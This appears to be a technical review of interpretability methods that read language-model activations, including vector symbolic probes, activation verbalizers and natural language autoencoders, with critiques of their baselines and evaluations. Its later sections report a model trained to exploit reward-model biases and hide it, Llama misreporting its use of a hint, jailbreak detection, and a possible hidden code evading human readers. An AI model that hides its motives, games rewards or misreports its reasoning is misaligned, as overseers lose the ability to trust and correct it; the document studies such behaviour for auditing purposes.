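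In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, position largely determined one Gemma 2 model's answers near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the model relied more on the other two signals. A formula combining all three signals reached 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

The last token's activation also need not summarize all the text before it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B on texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that the last token's activation does not encode the contents of all the boxes.

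### Several links at one token

A single activation can hold more than one link between concepts. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on the activations at the full stops. The probes decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. The directions for the two were nearly unrelated (the correlation between the probe weights was 0.11), so "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" are different features.

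The model used the second kind of feature to work out who came after Alice, but not to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", although a probe could have answered from it. This may explain why most of the models tested, including GPT-4o, surprisingly struggled to answer what Bob prepares when given "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks". This wording makes a model likely to store two links at the word "food". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

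Tensor products describe such role-dependent directions fairly well. Zhang and McCoy fitted them to activations at the end of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They explained over 60% of the variance in three language models and over 90% in three models built to represent whole sentences. Zhang and McCoy then used the fitted tensor products to calculate how an activation should change when the subject changes. Adding this difference to the activation had almost exactly the same effect on the model's output as copying in an activation from another prompt. McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from subject to object in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

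These fits don't establish that the model combines words and roles by multiplication. The fitting procedure is free to choose the role vectors and a final linear map, so in effect it fits a separate linear map for each role, applied to a shared set of word vectors. A list with a separate vector for every combination of word and role would fit at least as well. The better evidence for a shared rule is that the formula also worked for combinations missing from its training data, such as "scientist" as the subject when that word had appeared only in other roles.

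Completely new words are a harder test. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell who acted on whom in sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse. The probes were about 98% accurate at the last token of the sentence in three models. But on a pair missing from their training, accuracy fell to about 28%, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute this below-chance result to the probing setup. Whatever the cause, the 98% accuracy doesn't establish a general direction for "the one who acts".

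The same study also tested probes on the part of the activation that the Jacobian lens can translate into words. These probes were only 57–59% accurate, no better than probes on a random part of the same size. A monitor that lists the words "model", "user" and "deceive" could therefore miss who plans to deceive whom, even when the full activation contains that information.

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of algebra in the weights of GPT-2 Small. They found nearly orthogonal word vectors and suggest that the model binds these vectors by multiplying them with matrices. For over 80% of first-layer neurons, they could build a plain sum, mostly of word vectors, whose cosine similarity with the neuron's input weights was at least 0.5.

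That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the words were chosen to fit. If one picks the 40 vectors closest to a given direction from 50,000 random ones in 768 dimensions (the size of GPT-2 Small's activations), their sum typically has a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction. The words themselves are better evidence, since one neuron's list consists largely of first names, which chance wouldn't produce. This supports bundling (holding several concepts in one vector) but gives little evidence about binding (recording the links between them).

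None of these studies found a language model that multiplies concept vectors entry by entry. A decoder can still use the multiply-add-permute code for its output, even if the model represents links differently, but it may add links that aren't in the activation. If an activation contains "Mexico" and "peso" as an unlinked set, a network trained on correct country–currency pairs can still output "Mexico ⊙ peso". Checking for this would require texts that pair the concepts in unfamiliar ways, such as a story in which Mexico adopts the krone.

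## Does a vector symbolic decoder find the answer inside the model?

Bronzini and colleagues built their hyperdimensional probe for prompts like "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". A trained network turns the model's activations into a vector in the multiply-add-permute code, and unbinding then recovers "peso". The probe finds the right answer much more often than the methods they compared it with. But its training included the same word pairs as the test, so the network may have learned Mexico's currency during training instead of reading it from the model's activations.

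### From the last colon to "peso"

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models tested, the researchers leave out "peso", run the model on the rest of the prompt, and save the activations at the last colon from layers 16 to 32. This gives 17 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Adjacent layers are very similar (correlation about 0.9), so a clustering algorithm sorts the 17 vectors into five groups, mostly of neighbouring layers. The researchers average each group and add up the five averages to get a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

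With the compression, the decoder for OLMo-2 32B needs 71 million parameters instead of 742 million. But the sum includes the last layer, which has to contain "peso" if that is the model's next word, so finding "peso" in the sum doesn't show whether any earlier layer contained it.

A three-layer network then maps the sum to 4,096 outputs between −1 and 1. For this prompt, its training target is

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\big(\phi_{\text{Denmark}} \odot \phi_{\text{krone}} + \phi_{\text{Mexico}} \odot \phi_{\text{peso}}\big).$$

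The target contains "peso" even though the prompt doesn't, and it does so whether or not the language model knows the answer.

Reading the output means unbinding it with "Mexico" and checking which of the 2,996 concepts have a cosine above 0.1 with the result. If the output were perfect, "peso" would have a cosine of about 0.5.

One step in this procedure requires knowing the right answer. The researchers try unbinding with "Denmark", "krone", "Mexico" and combinations of them, and keep the choice whose result best matches the words in the prompt or the target. But always using the last key ("Mexico" here) would probably give almost the same results, because it was the best choice in 80% of cases, including nearly all the successes.

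### What would a constant output score?

On held-out prompts in the training format, the networks' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the targets. The networks got 93% of the entries right on average, and 94% for Llama 3.1. Bronzini and colleagues call the remaining 6% a negligible error.

As a baseline for these figures, shuffled activations gave a cosine of 0.500 and an accuracy of 75.0%. A constant output would score the same if ties became −1, as the previous section suggested.

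The code of Torchhd (2023), the library that the researchers used for their codebook, supports that explanation. Its function for restoring a bundle to +1s and −1s "sets all positive entries to +1 and all other entries to -1". The documentation of a similar Torchhd function, *hard_quantize*, gives an example in which two bundled vectors sum to 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, and the result is 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1.

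This doesn't prove that the probe's own code calls either function. But the reported baseline rules out the obvious alternatives:

| What happens to ties | Cosine of a vector of −1s with the targets | Entries it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| Stay at 0, and count as −1 only for accuracy | 0 | 75% |
| Become −1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Reported with shuffled activations | 0.500 | 75.0% |

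The training loss is also consistent with this explanation. If three quarters of the target entries are −1, the loss pushes a network without useful input towards a constant output between −0.8 and −1, depending on how one of the loss's terms is calculated. The reported average of −0.88 is within that range.

So 94% should be compared with 75%, not 50%. The network would average 93% if it produced both pairs perfectly for about 71% of the prompts and did no better than a constant output for the rest.

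Still, the networks do more than copy the example from the prompt. Suppose a network had only the Danish pair. Where that pair has a −1, the target is always −1, because the sum is either −2 or a tie, and ties become −1. Where it has a +1, the target depends on the Mexican pair and is as likely to be +1 as −1. The network would therefore get 75% of the entries right, the same as by always answering −1. To reach 93%, it must also have "Mexico ⊙ peso".

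### The analogy test

The prompts come from two standard collections of analogies, with some arithmetic added. They cover 52 types of relation, including currencies, past tenses and doubling a number. Combining the pairs within each type gave 114,099 prompts, and variations such as swapping keys and values increased the training set to 395,944.

For the main test, the researchers reworded the prompts as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and read the activations at the final "to". The network had been trained only on activations from colons. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method found the right answer. For the lens and the probe, only the top-ranked result counts.

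| Model | Model's next token | Model's top five tokens | Logit lens | Autoencoder, top 10 latents | Hyperdimensional probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 69.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 36.9 | 65.4 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 54.6 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 75.3 | 58.5 | 74.9 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 52.6 | 87.9 |
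| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 50.1 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 86.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 83.2 |

The probe returned the target together with its key, such as "peso" with "Mexico", in 76% of cases on average. It found no concept in 12%, whereas the logit lens found none in about 30%. When the lens found nothing, the probe still returned the key and the target 57% of the time. The lens found the answer in about a fifth of the cases where the probe found nothing, so the probe misses some answers that a method that needs no training can find.

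Bronzini and colleagues also use the probe to compare what the models represent. It returned all the words in the prompt along with the target in 4.4% of cases for OLMo-2 and 1.1% for GPT-2, which they take as a sign that OLMo-2 has a richer representation of the context. This interpretation is doubtful because the training target always contains both pairs, so a perfect network would output all four words for every prompt and every model. Which of those words appear in the results depends largely on which concept the procedure unbinds with.

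### Why does the probe find nothing in arithmetic?

On arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concept in 91% of cases for OLMo-2 and 88% for Llama 4 Scout. The rate was 1–2% for analogies about word forms and about 5% for facts. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that arithmetic analogies require more abstract reasoning and are rare in training text.

The probe's training may also have contributed. The variations more than tripled the training material but added only seven arithmetic prompts (from 6,816 to 6,823), so arithmetic's share fell from 6% to under 2%. That can't be the whole explanation, because doubling still had nearly as many examples as currencies (2,918 against 2,983).

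Another possibility is that the network can't recover the prompt's number from the activation. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that the model's state is, in the paper's words, conceptually blank. Checking how often the models complete these prompts correctly would help. If Llama 4 Scout can double 98, its last layer must contain the answer, and the probe missed it.

### How fair are the comparisons?

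The logit lens had some advantages, since the answer could appear at any layer in the upper half of the model and a fragment such as "pes" counted as "peso". But its candidates were the model's whole vocabulary, while the probe's were 2,996 concepts that all came from the test material. Limiting the lens to the first tokens of those concepts would have made the comparison fairer. The lens also had no training on the task, whereas the probe was trained on the right answers to hundreds of thousands of prompts.

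The autoencoders were at a disadvantage. Bronzini and colleagues trained them on the same summed activations, all from the last token of short analogies in one format. Even with the added variations, they had at most about 277,000 training vectors. By comparison, most latents in the data-scaling study described earlier were still changing after 25 million tokens.

The researchers then named each latent after the ten tokens it promotes most, according to the unembedding matrix. But the latents' directions belong to a sum over half the model's layers, which the matrix was not designed to decode. The poor result for GPT-2 (6.3%) may be due more to the names than to the latents. For the prompt about the king's son, the OLMo-2 autoencoder returned "man", "human", "girl", "boy" and "gender". These are sensible concepts for an analogy about gender, but they count as a failure because none is "daughter".

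The scoring was also generous because ten latents with ten tokens each give up to 100 chances to match the target. With the top 100 latents, the autoencoders matched the target in 82% of cases, about as often as the probe, but with up to 1,000 chances.

Bronzini and colleagues respond that other ways of naming latents would not change the basic difference between the methods, since autoencoders find features without labels specifying which ones matter. That's true, but it also means the comparison mostly shows the value of having labels.

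The paper lacks the most useful baseline, an ordinary supervised probe that takes the same summed activations and predicts the answer directly, choosing from the same 2,996 concepts. The paper accepts that its decoder is a supervised probe but says that comparing it with others would require fundamentally different approaches. This isn't convincing, because the activations and labels already exist. If a plain classifier also reached 83%, the vector symbolic code would be a convenient output format, not the reason for the result.

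### Reading "peso" or supplying it

The rewording changed the prompts' format but kept the same pairs. Training used a random 70% of the original prompts, and the test covers all 114,099 prompts, so about 70% of the test prompts are reworded training prompts with the same four words.

Nearly all the others also contain pairs seen in training. If a relation has 30 pairs, each is the answer to 29 prompts. The chance that a random split keeps all 29 out of training is $0.3^{29}$, or less than one in a quadrillion. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices hold out whole pairs.

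The network could therefore score well without finding "peso" in the activation. It would only have to detect that the prompt is about Mexico and currency, then output the vector it learned for that pair. Judging by the number of prompts per relation, the corpus has roughly 2,000 pairs, which would take about 8 million binary entries to store. The network has ample room for these, with at least 55 million parameters, and it went through the training data 421 times on average.

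Bronzini and colleagues recognize the problem and say they could not measure how well their precautions work. One precaution is that some keys have several partners, such as Australia, which goes with Canberra, English and Australian. A probe that had merely memorized pairs might return the wrong partner, and this happened in only about 2% of cases. But a probe that recognized both the country and the relation would also rarely make this mistake. The example in the prompt shows which relation is meant, and information about it may well reach the last token.

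They also argue that the network should memorize less because it learns to produce vectors in a code instead of performing the task directly. However, the vector for "Mexico ⊙ peso" is still a label for the pair, and a network with enough parameters can memorize a label of 4,096 entries just as well as a single word.

The two control tests, both run on Llama 3.1, don't settle whether the probe finds the answer inside the model. With shuffled activations, the probe found the target in 8.0% of cases, compared with 89.1% normally. This shows that the probe depends on the activation, but a network that reads only "Mexico" from the activation would depend on it too. Given an activation from a prompt about something else, that network would output some other pair.

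In the second control, the researchers unbound the output with concepts unrelated to the prompt, and the score was 9.9%. This control mainly tests the algebra, because multiplying "Mexico ⊙ peso" by an unrelated vector gives noise regardless of where the network got "peso".

The paper credits both tests to Hewitt and Liang, but they used a different control, with random labels, which would have tested directly for memorization.

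### What would settle it?

Three further tests could show whether a network reads the answer from the model or supplies it itself. The table compares the results expected from each kind of network in the existing experiments and in these tests.

| Test | Network reads "peso" | Network reads "Mexico" and supplies "peso" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs, new wording | Finds "peso" | Finds "peso" |
| Shuffled activations | Fails | Fails |
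| Unbinding with unrelated concepts | Fails | Fails |
| Pair absent from training | Can find "peso" | Fails |
| Text in which Mexico uses the krone | Finds "krone" | Finds "peso" |
| Answer the model does not know | Fails | Finds the answer it learned in training |

The test with new pairs must still use words that appear in the probe's training data. For example, one could train the probe on "peso" paired with Argentina and on "Mexico" paired with its capital and language, then test it on Mexico's currency.

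The decoder could fail this test even if the activation contains "peso". The code gives each new pair a vector unrelated to those of the other pairs, so the network can produce that vector only if it has learned to multiply concept vectors. Adding the vectors for "Mexico" and "peso" instead would test more fairly whether the activation contains the answer.

Pairing familiar words in new ways would distinguish the two explanations. A prompt could state that Denmark now uses the peso and Mexico the krone, then ask for Mexico's currency. The test would include only prompts where the model itself answers "krone". If the probe still returned "peso", it would be drawing on an association from its own training.

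One test would be to pair each country with an arbitrary word, such as "violin" for Mexico, and train the network on those answers, which the model can't have learned. The prompts and activations could stay the same. If the probe then returned "violin" on reworded prompts about as often as it now returns "peso", the 83% would be very weak evidence that models represent the answer.

Existing results hint that the probe can find the answer inside the model. For all six models, the probe found the answer more often than the model ranked it among its top five tokens. Llama 4 Scout left the right word out of its top five on half the prompts, and on those the probe still returned the key and the target 70% of the time. Bronzini and colleagues conclude that the model represents the answer but often fails to output it.

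The probe plausibly finds the answer inside Llama 4 Scout, because the lens found it in 77% of cases without any training, and 76% of the model's own predictions were just a space. For GPT-2, the probe scored 69%, but the lens found the answer in only 30% of cases and the model's next token was right in only 27%, so the probe's score could largely come from its training. The same doubt applies to OLMo-2's result on the prompt about the king's son. The probe returned "daughter", which was paired with "son" in its training, although the model ranked that word 37th and the lens found nothing.

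### Questions about a passage

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. It uses SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. The codebook contains nouns, verbs and adjectives from the questions and answers, and the training targets are bundles without binding. For "What was the name of the ship", the target contains "name" and "ship". The target includes the answer only once the answer appears in the text, so this training doesn't directly teach the network to produce answers before they appear.

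The network's outputs matched the targets less well, with a cosine of 0.53 for Llama 3.1, against 0.24 for shuffled activations. This lower baseline also fits the tie rule. A vector of −1s scores about 0 on bundles with an odd number of concepts, where ties are impossible, and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on bundles of two, four or six. An equal mix of odd and even bundles would therefore average close to 0.2.

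Bronzini and colleagues then gave the models 10,000 questions, each preceded by its passage, and applied the probe before the first token of the model's answer and again before the last. Between those two points, the concepts found in Llama 3.1 became 4.8% less similar to the question on average, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. Their similarity to the correct answer did not fall. The researchers suggest that Llama's mistakes may come from losing focus on the question.

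One example is the question "What do laboratories try to produce hydrogen from?" The correct answer is "solar energy and water", but Llama wrote "water and heat". Before the answer, the probe found "try", "produce", "hydrogen", "solar" and "water". By the end, it no longer found "hydrogen" or "try", and "energy" had appeared.

The effect is small, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the share of question-related concepts left at the end and the quality of the answer. A shift towards the answer is expected anyway once the model has written most of it, and the data don't show whether losing the question-related concepts causes mistakes or merely accompanies them. Because SQuAD passages always contain the answer, the decoder could find "solar" before the answer begins even if the model hadn't chosen it yet.

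In GPT-2, by contrast, the concepts became 13.7% less similar to the question, but the drop was no larger when its answer was wrong. Only 21% of its outputs contained the correct answer, so there were few correct outputs to compare with.

### Steering the language of the output

The probe only maps activations to concepts, so it can't be used to change a concept in the model and test the effect. Bronzini and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for a preliminary experiment on languages. Its first half turns an activation into the code for a language, such as German, and its second half turns the code back into an activation. It got 99% of the code's entries right, and the rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals.

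They then used the second half to produce a direction $v$ for each language, and changed the model's activations according to

$$\hat h = h - (h \cdot v_{\text{source}})\,v_{\text{source}} + \alpha\, v^{\perp}_{\text{target}}.$$

This removes the activation's component along the direction for the original language and adds the direction for the new one, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. After a French sentence about a place in Utah, the model continued in Spanish with a sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol. Across the 56 pairs of different languages, the accuracy of the output language averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.96.

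So the directions affect the output, at least for some languages. But a simpler method might work just as well. If the code contains only the language, the second half of the network can at best return something like the average activation for that language. Subtracting one language's average activation from another's would give a similar direction without any vector symbolic code, but the experiment doesn't compare the two methods. The experiment also uses only one concept at a time, with no binding, so it can't show whether "peso" was in the activation at the last colon.

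## Can a language model describe an activation in words, and is the description true?

The decoders described so far can return only items from a fixed list, such as tokens, latents or the concepts in a codebook. A verbalizer writes free text, so it can also describe things that aren't on such a list, such as a suspicion that a question is a trick. But a verbalizer is itself a language model and has already learned what Mexico's currency is, so it can supply "peso" without getting it from the activation, even more easily than a trained probe can.

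### From patching to question answering

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. To read the activation at the word "Mexico", a researcher saves it, runs the model on a second prompt such as "The currency of X is", and replaces the activation at "X" with the saved one. The remaining layers process the vector as if it had arisen there, and the model may continue with "peso". If the second prompt runs on a different model, researchers first have to fit a map from the original model's activations to that model's.

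The method doesn't specify the layer at which to insert the vector, so evaluations usually try every layer and count the reading as correct if any output contains the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 32 chances per question.

LatentQA instead trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. For example, if a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the researchers know what the model's later activations should be about and train the verbalizer to answer accordingly. The verbalizer receives the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

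Researchers call these general-purpose verbalizers activation oracles. Their training often starts with a simpler task, such as reproducing up to 50 tokens of the text just before the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. In a test about getting past electronic locks, one explained the model's answer with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse, but any question gives a verbalizer information it can use to guess the answer.

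### Answering without the activation

Researchers usually test these methods by asking for facts, such as a country's currency. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether such questions can be answered without the activation. They call information "privileged" if one can get it from the model's internal state but not from its input or by prompting it. As a baseline, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, with no activation. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of the six tasks and the average over all six.

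| Method | Country's currency | Athlete's sport | Star's constellation | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which disadvantaged the text-only baseline because its answers tended to be longer.

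These results don't show that the trained verbalizer ignores the activation. But like the hyperdimensional probe, it could pass the test by decoding only "Mexico" from the activation and supplying "peso" from its own knowledge. To test whether the activations contain enough of the input for this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. Answering from the reconstructed text scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.78 for the verbalizer at the same layer. On some other tasks, it scored lower than the verbalizer, such as 0.58 against 0.68 on athletes' playing positions.

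To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer never saw. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted the stereotypes for their name, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so that the names no longer gave a clue, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers also matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts that the target model had learned, so its answers were evidently based on the names.

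In the hardest version, with made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored 0.00 on all six attributes. These scores are less conclusive than they look, because the verbalizer would have had to spell out the names of countries it had never encountered, and the attributes may not have been in the activations in a readable form. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, even a linear probe got only 18–38% right.

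A reversed version of the test is stronger evidence against the verbalizers. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target model, on the made-up facts. A verbalizer that described only information from the target model would never name these countries and foods. Yet the LatentQA verbalizer gave answers matching the made-up facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24–50% of the time. Some of these matches were surely lucky guesses from a short list of possible answers, but that list could only have come from the verbalizer.

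### Forcing the answer through a list of concepts

One remedy is to limit what the verbalizer receives and let people inspect it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put an encoder much like that of a TopK sparse autoencoder between the activation and the verbalizer:

$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

For each token, the encoder keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns these 16 values back into a vector, and the verbalizer (which Huang and colleagues call the decoder) receives only that vector and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to fit the answer.

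Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues split web texts into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama 3.1 8B processes the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations of the middle piece, and the verbalizer predicts the last piece. This requires no labels and trains the encoder to pass on whatever helps predict the following text. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the verbalizer learns to answer questions about attributes the model infers about a user, such as whether the user is married. On attributes not covered in this stage, the system did about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer with access to the full activations, if the first stage used at least 36 million tokens.

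Huang and colleagues then tried it on cases where the model explains its own behavior poorly. In one, they asked Llama for prime numbers it had not memorized, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The verbalizers revealed the hint far more often. The version without the 16-concept limit did best, and LatentQA was a close second. However, the verbalizers received activations from the message that contained the hint, so a second language model could have reported the hint just by reading that message.

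Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used only the greeting "Hi." as the text and added a vector for a concept, such as "oceans", to the activations. The text gave no clue to the concept, yet the concept decoder named something directly relevant much more often than LatentQA or the model itself did. This is good evidence that the decoder can read a concept from an activation, though an added vector may be easier to read than a concept the model arrives at by itself.

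The list of concepts is also useful for checking surprising answers. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the verbalizer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a machine-written label that mentions legal contexts and responsibility. But the label also mentions full stops and future events, so the concept might be active on harmless requests too. The check worked better for Llama's mistake of calling 9.11 larger than 9.9. The verbalizer mentioned dates in about 30% of its answers, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error.

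Removing the limit on concepts more than tripled how often the verbalizer recognized the harmful request in one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden information). But the version with 16 concepts did best on another kind, in which the request is part of a dream. It recognized the request 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for all other methods.

### Natural language autoencoders

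The trained verbalizers described so far learn from questions with known answers or from a task such as predicting text. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, uses the activation itself as the training target. It works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a second language model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes the average squared error of the round trip:

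$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where AV is the activation verbalizer and AR the activation reconstructor. The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must contain most of what the activation contains.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned affine map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The researchers compared three autoencoders for Claude models. All three use activations taken about two thirds of the way through the network and scaled to length 1.

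The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer can't, because its output consists of separate words and one cannot make a word slightly different to see whether the error falls. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

For the open models, the training procedure samples several descriptions of the same activation, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made at the start of training.

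That starting point matters because the reward doesn't require readable text. An untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, and some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, for which they had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.

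The warm start alone typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. So much of the final score comes from imitating another model's guesses about what a language model would attend to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

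### Tests with known answers

The researchers used five tasks where they could tell what the activation should contain to test whether the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, but some rose only a little. On a classification task, for example, the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Either the warm start had already taught the verbalizer most of what this task needs, or the remaining information was missing from the activation or hard to put into words.

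Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full text would do well on all five tasks, so they use the scores only to compare autoencoders with one another.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its makers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with the autoencoder and no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

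The verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so its weights also contained the fictional study, and it could have named the biases from memory. This hardly matters to an auditor, because a copy's memory also reveals what the model knows, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the activations. Autoencoders that read a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models, which suggests that the activations did affect the descriptions.

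The descriptions have been most useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which might have explained the switch. The researchers suspected that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in Russian, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

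### Hidden codes and false claims

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that hides information in the text from human readers. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences caused a large drop, but these changes also remove information. The tests make it unlikely that any such code depends on the exact wording.

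The descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. In the poetry example below, one description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. To test more descriptions, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract their checkable claims about the input text and compare those claims with the text. False claims were frequent, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

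Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly give the subject but name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. The warm start may have contributed to these errors, because its instructions encouraged Claude to include examples from the text in its summaries. A verbalizer trained on those summaries learns to write quotations whether or not the activation contains the words.

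Two signs help identify true claims. True claims tend to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting one harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The second effect varies too much to settle any individual case. Both findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's plans or suspicions.

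### Editing a description

A description of a plan is more credible if changing it changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the line break:

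$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as an ending, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on this model.

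The added vector may have made the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment is less open to this objection. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. However, the original even answers depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

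### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers, 0.8 for "Mexico" and 0.6 for "money".

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Is the description true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mexico" | (1, 0) | 0.40 | Yes |
| "Mexico and money" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | Yes |
| "Mexico and money, in a banker's letter" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | The letter is invented |
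| "Chile and music" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | No |

In the third row, the reconstructor doesn't use the letter, so the false detail doesn't lower the reward. In the last row, the two models have learned to use "Chile" for Mexico and "music" for money. This description gets a higher reward than "Mexico", which is true but incomplete. Translating the description into French wouldn't reveal the code, because the French words for "Chile" and "music" could work just as well.

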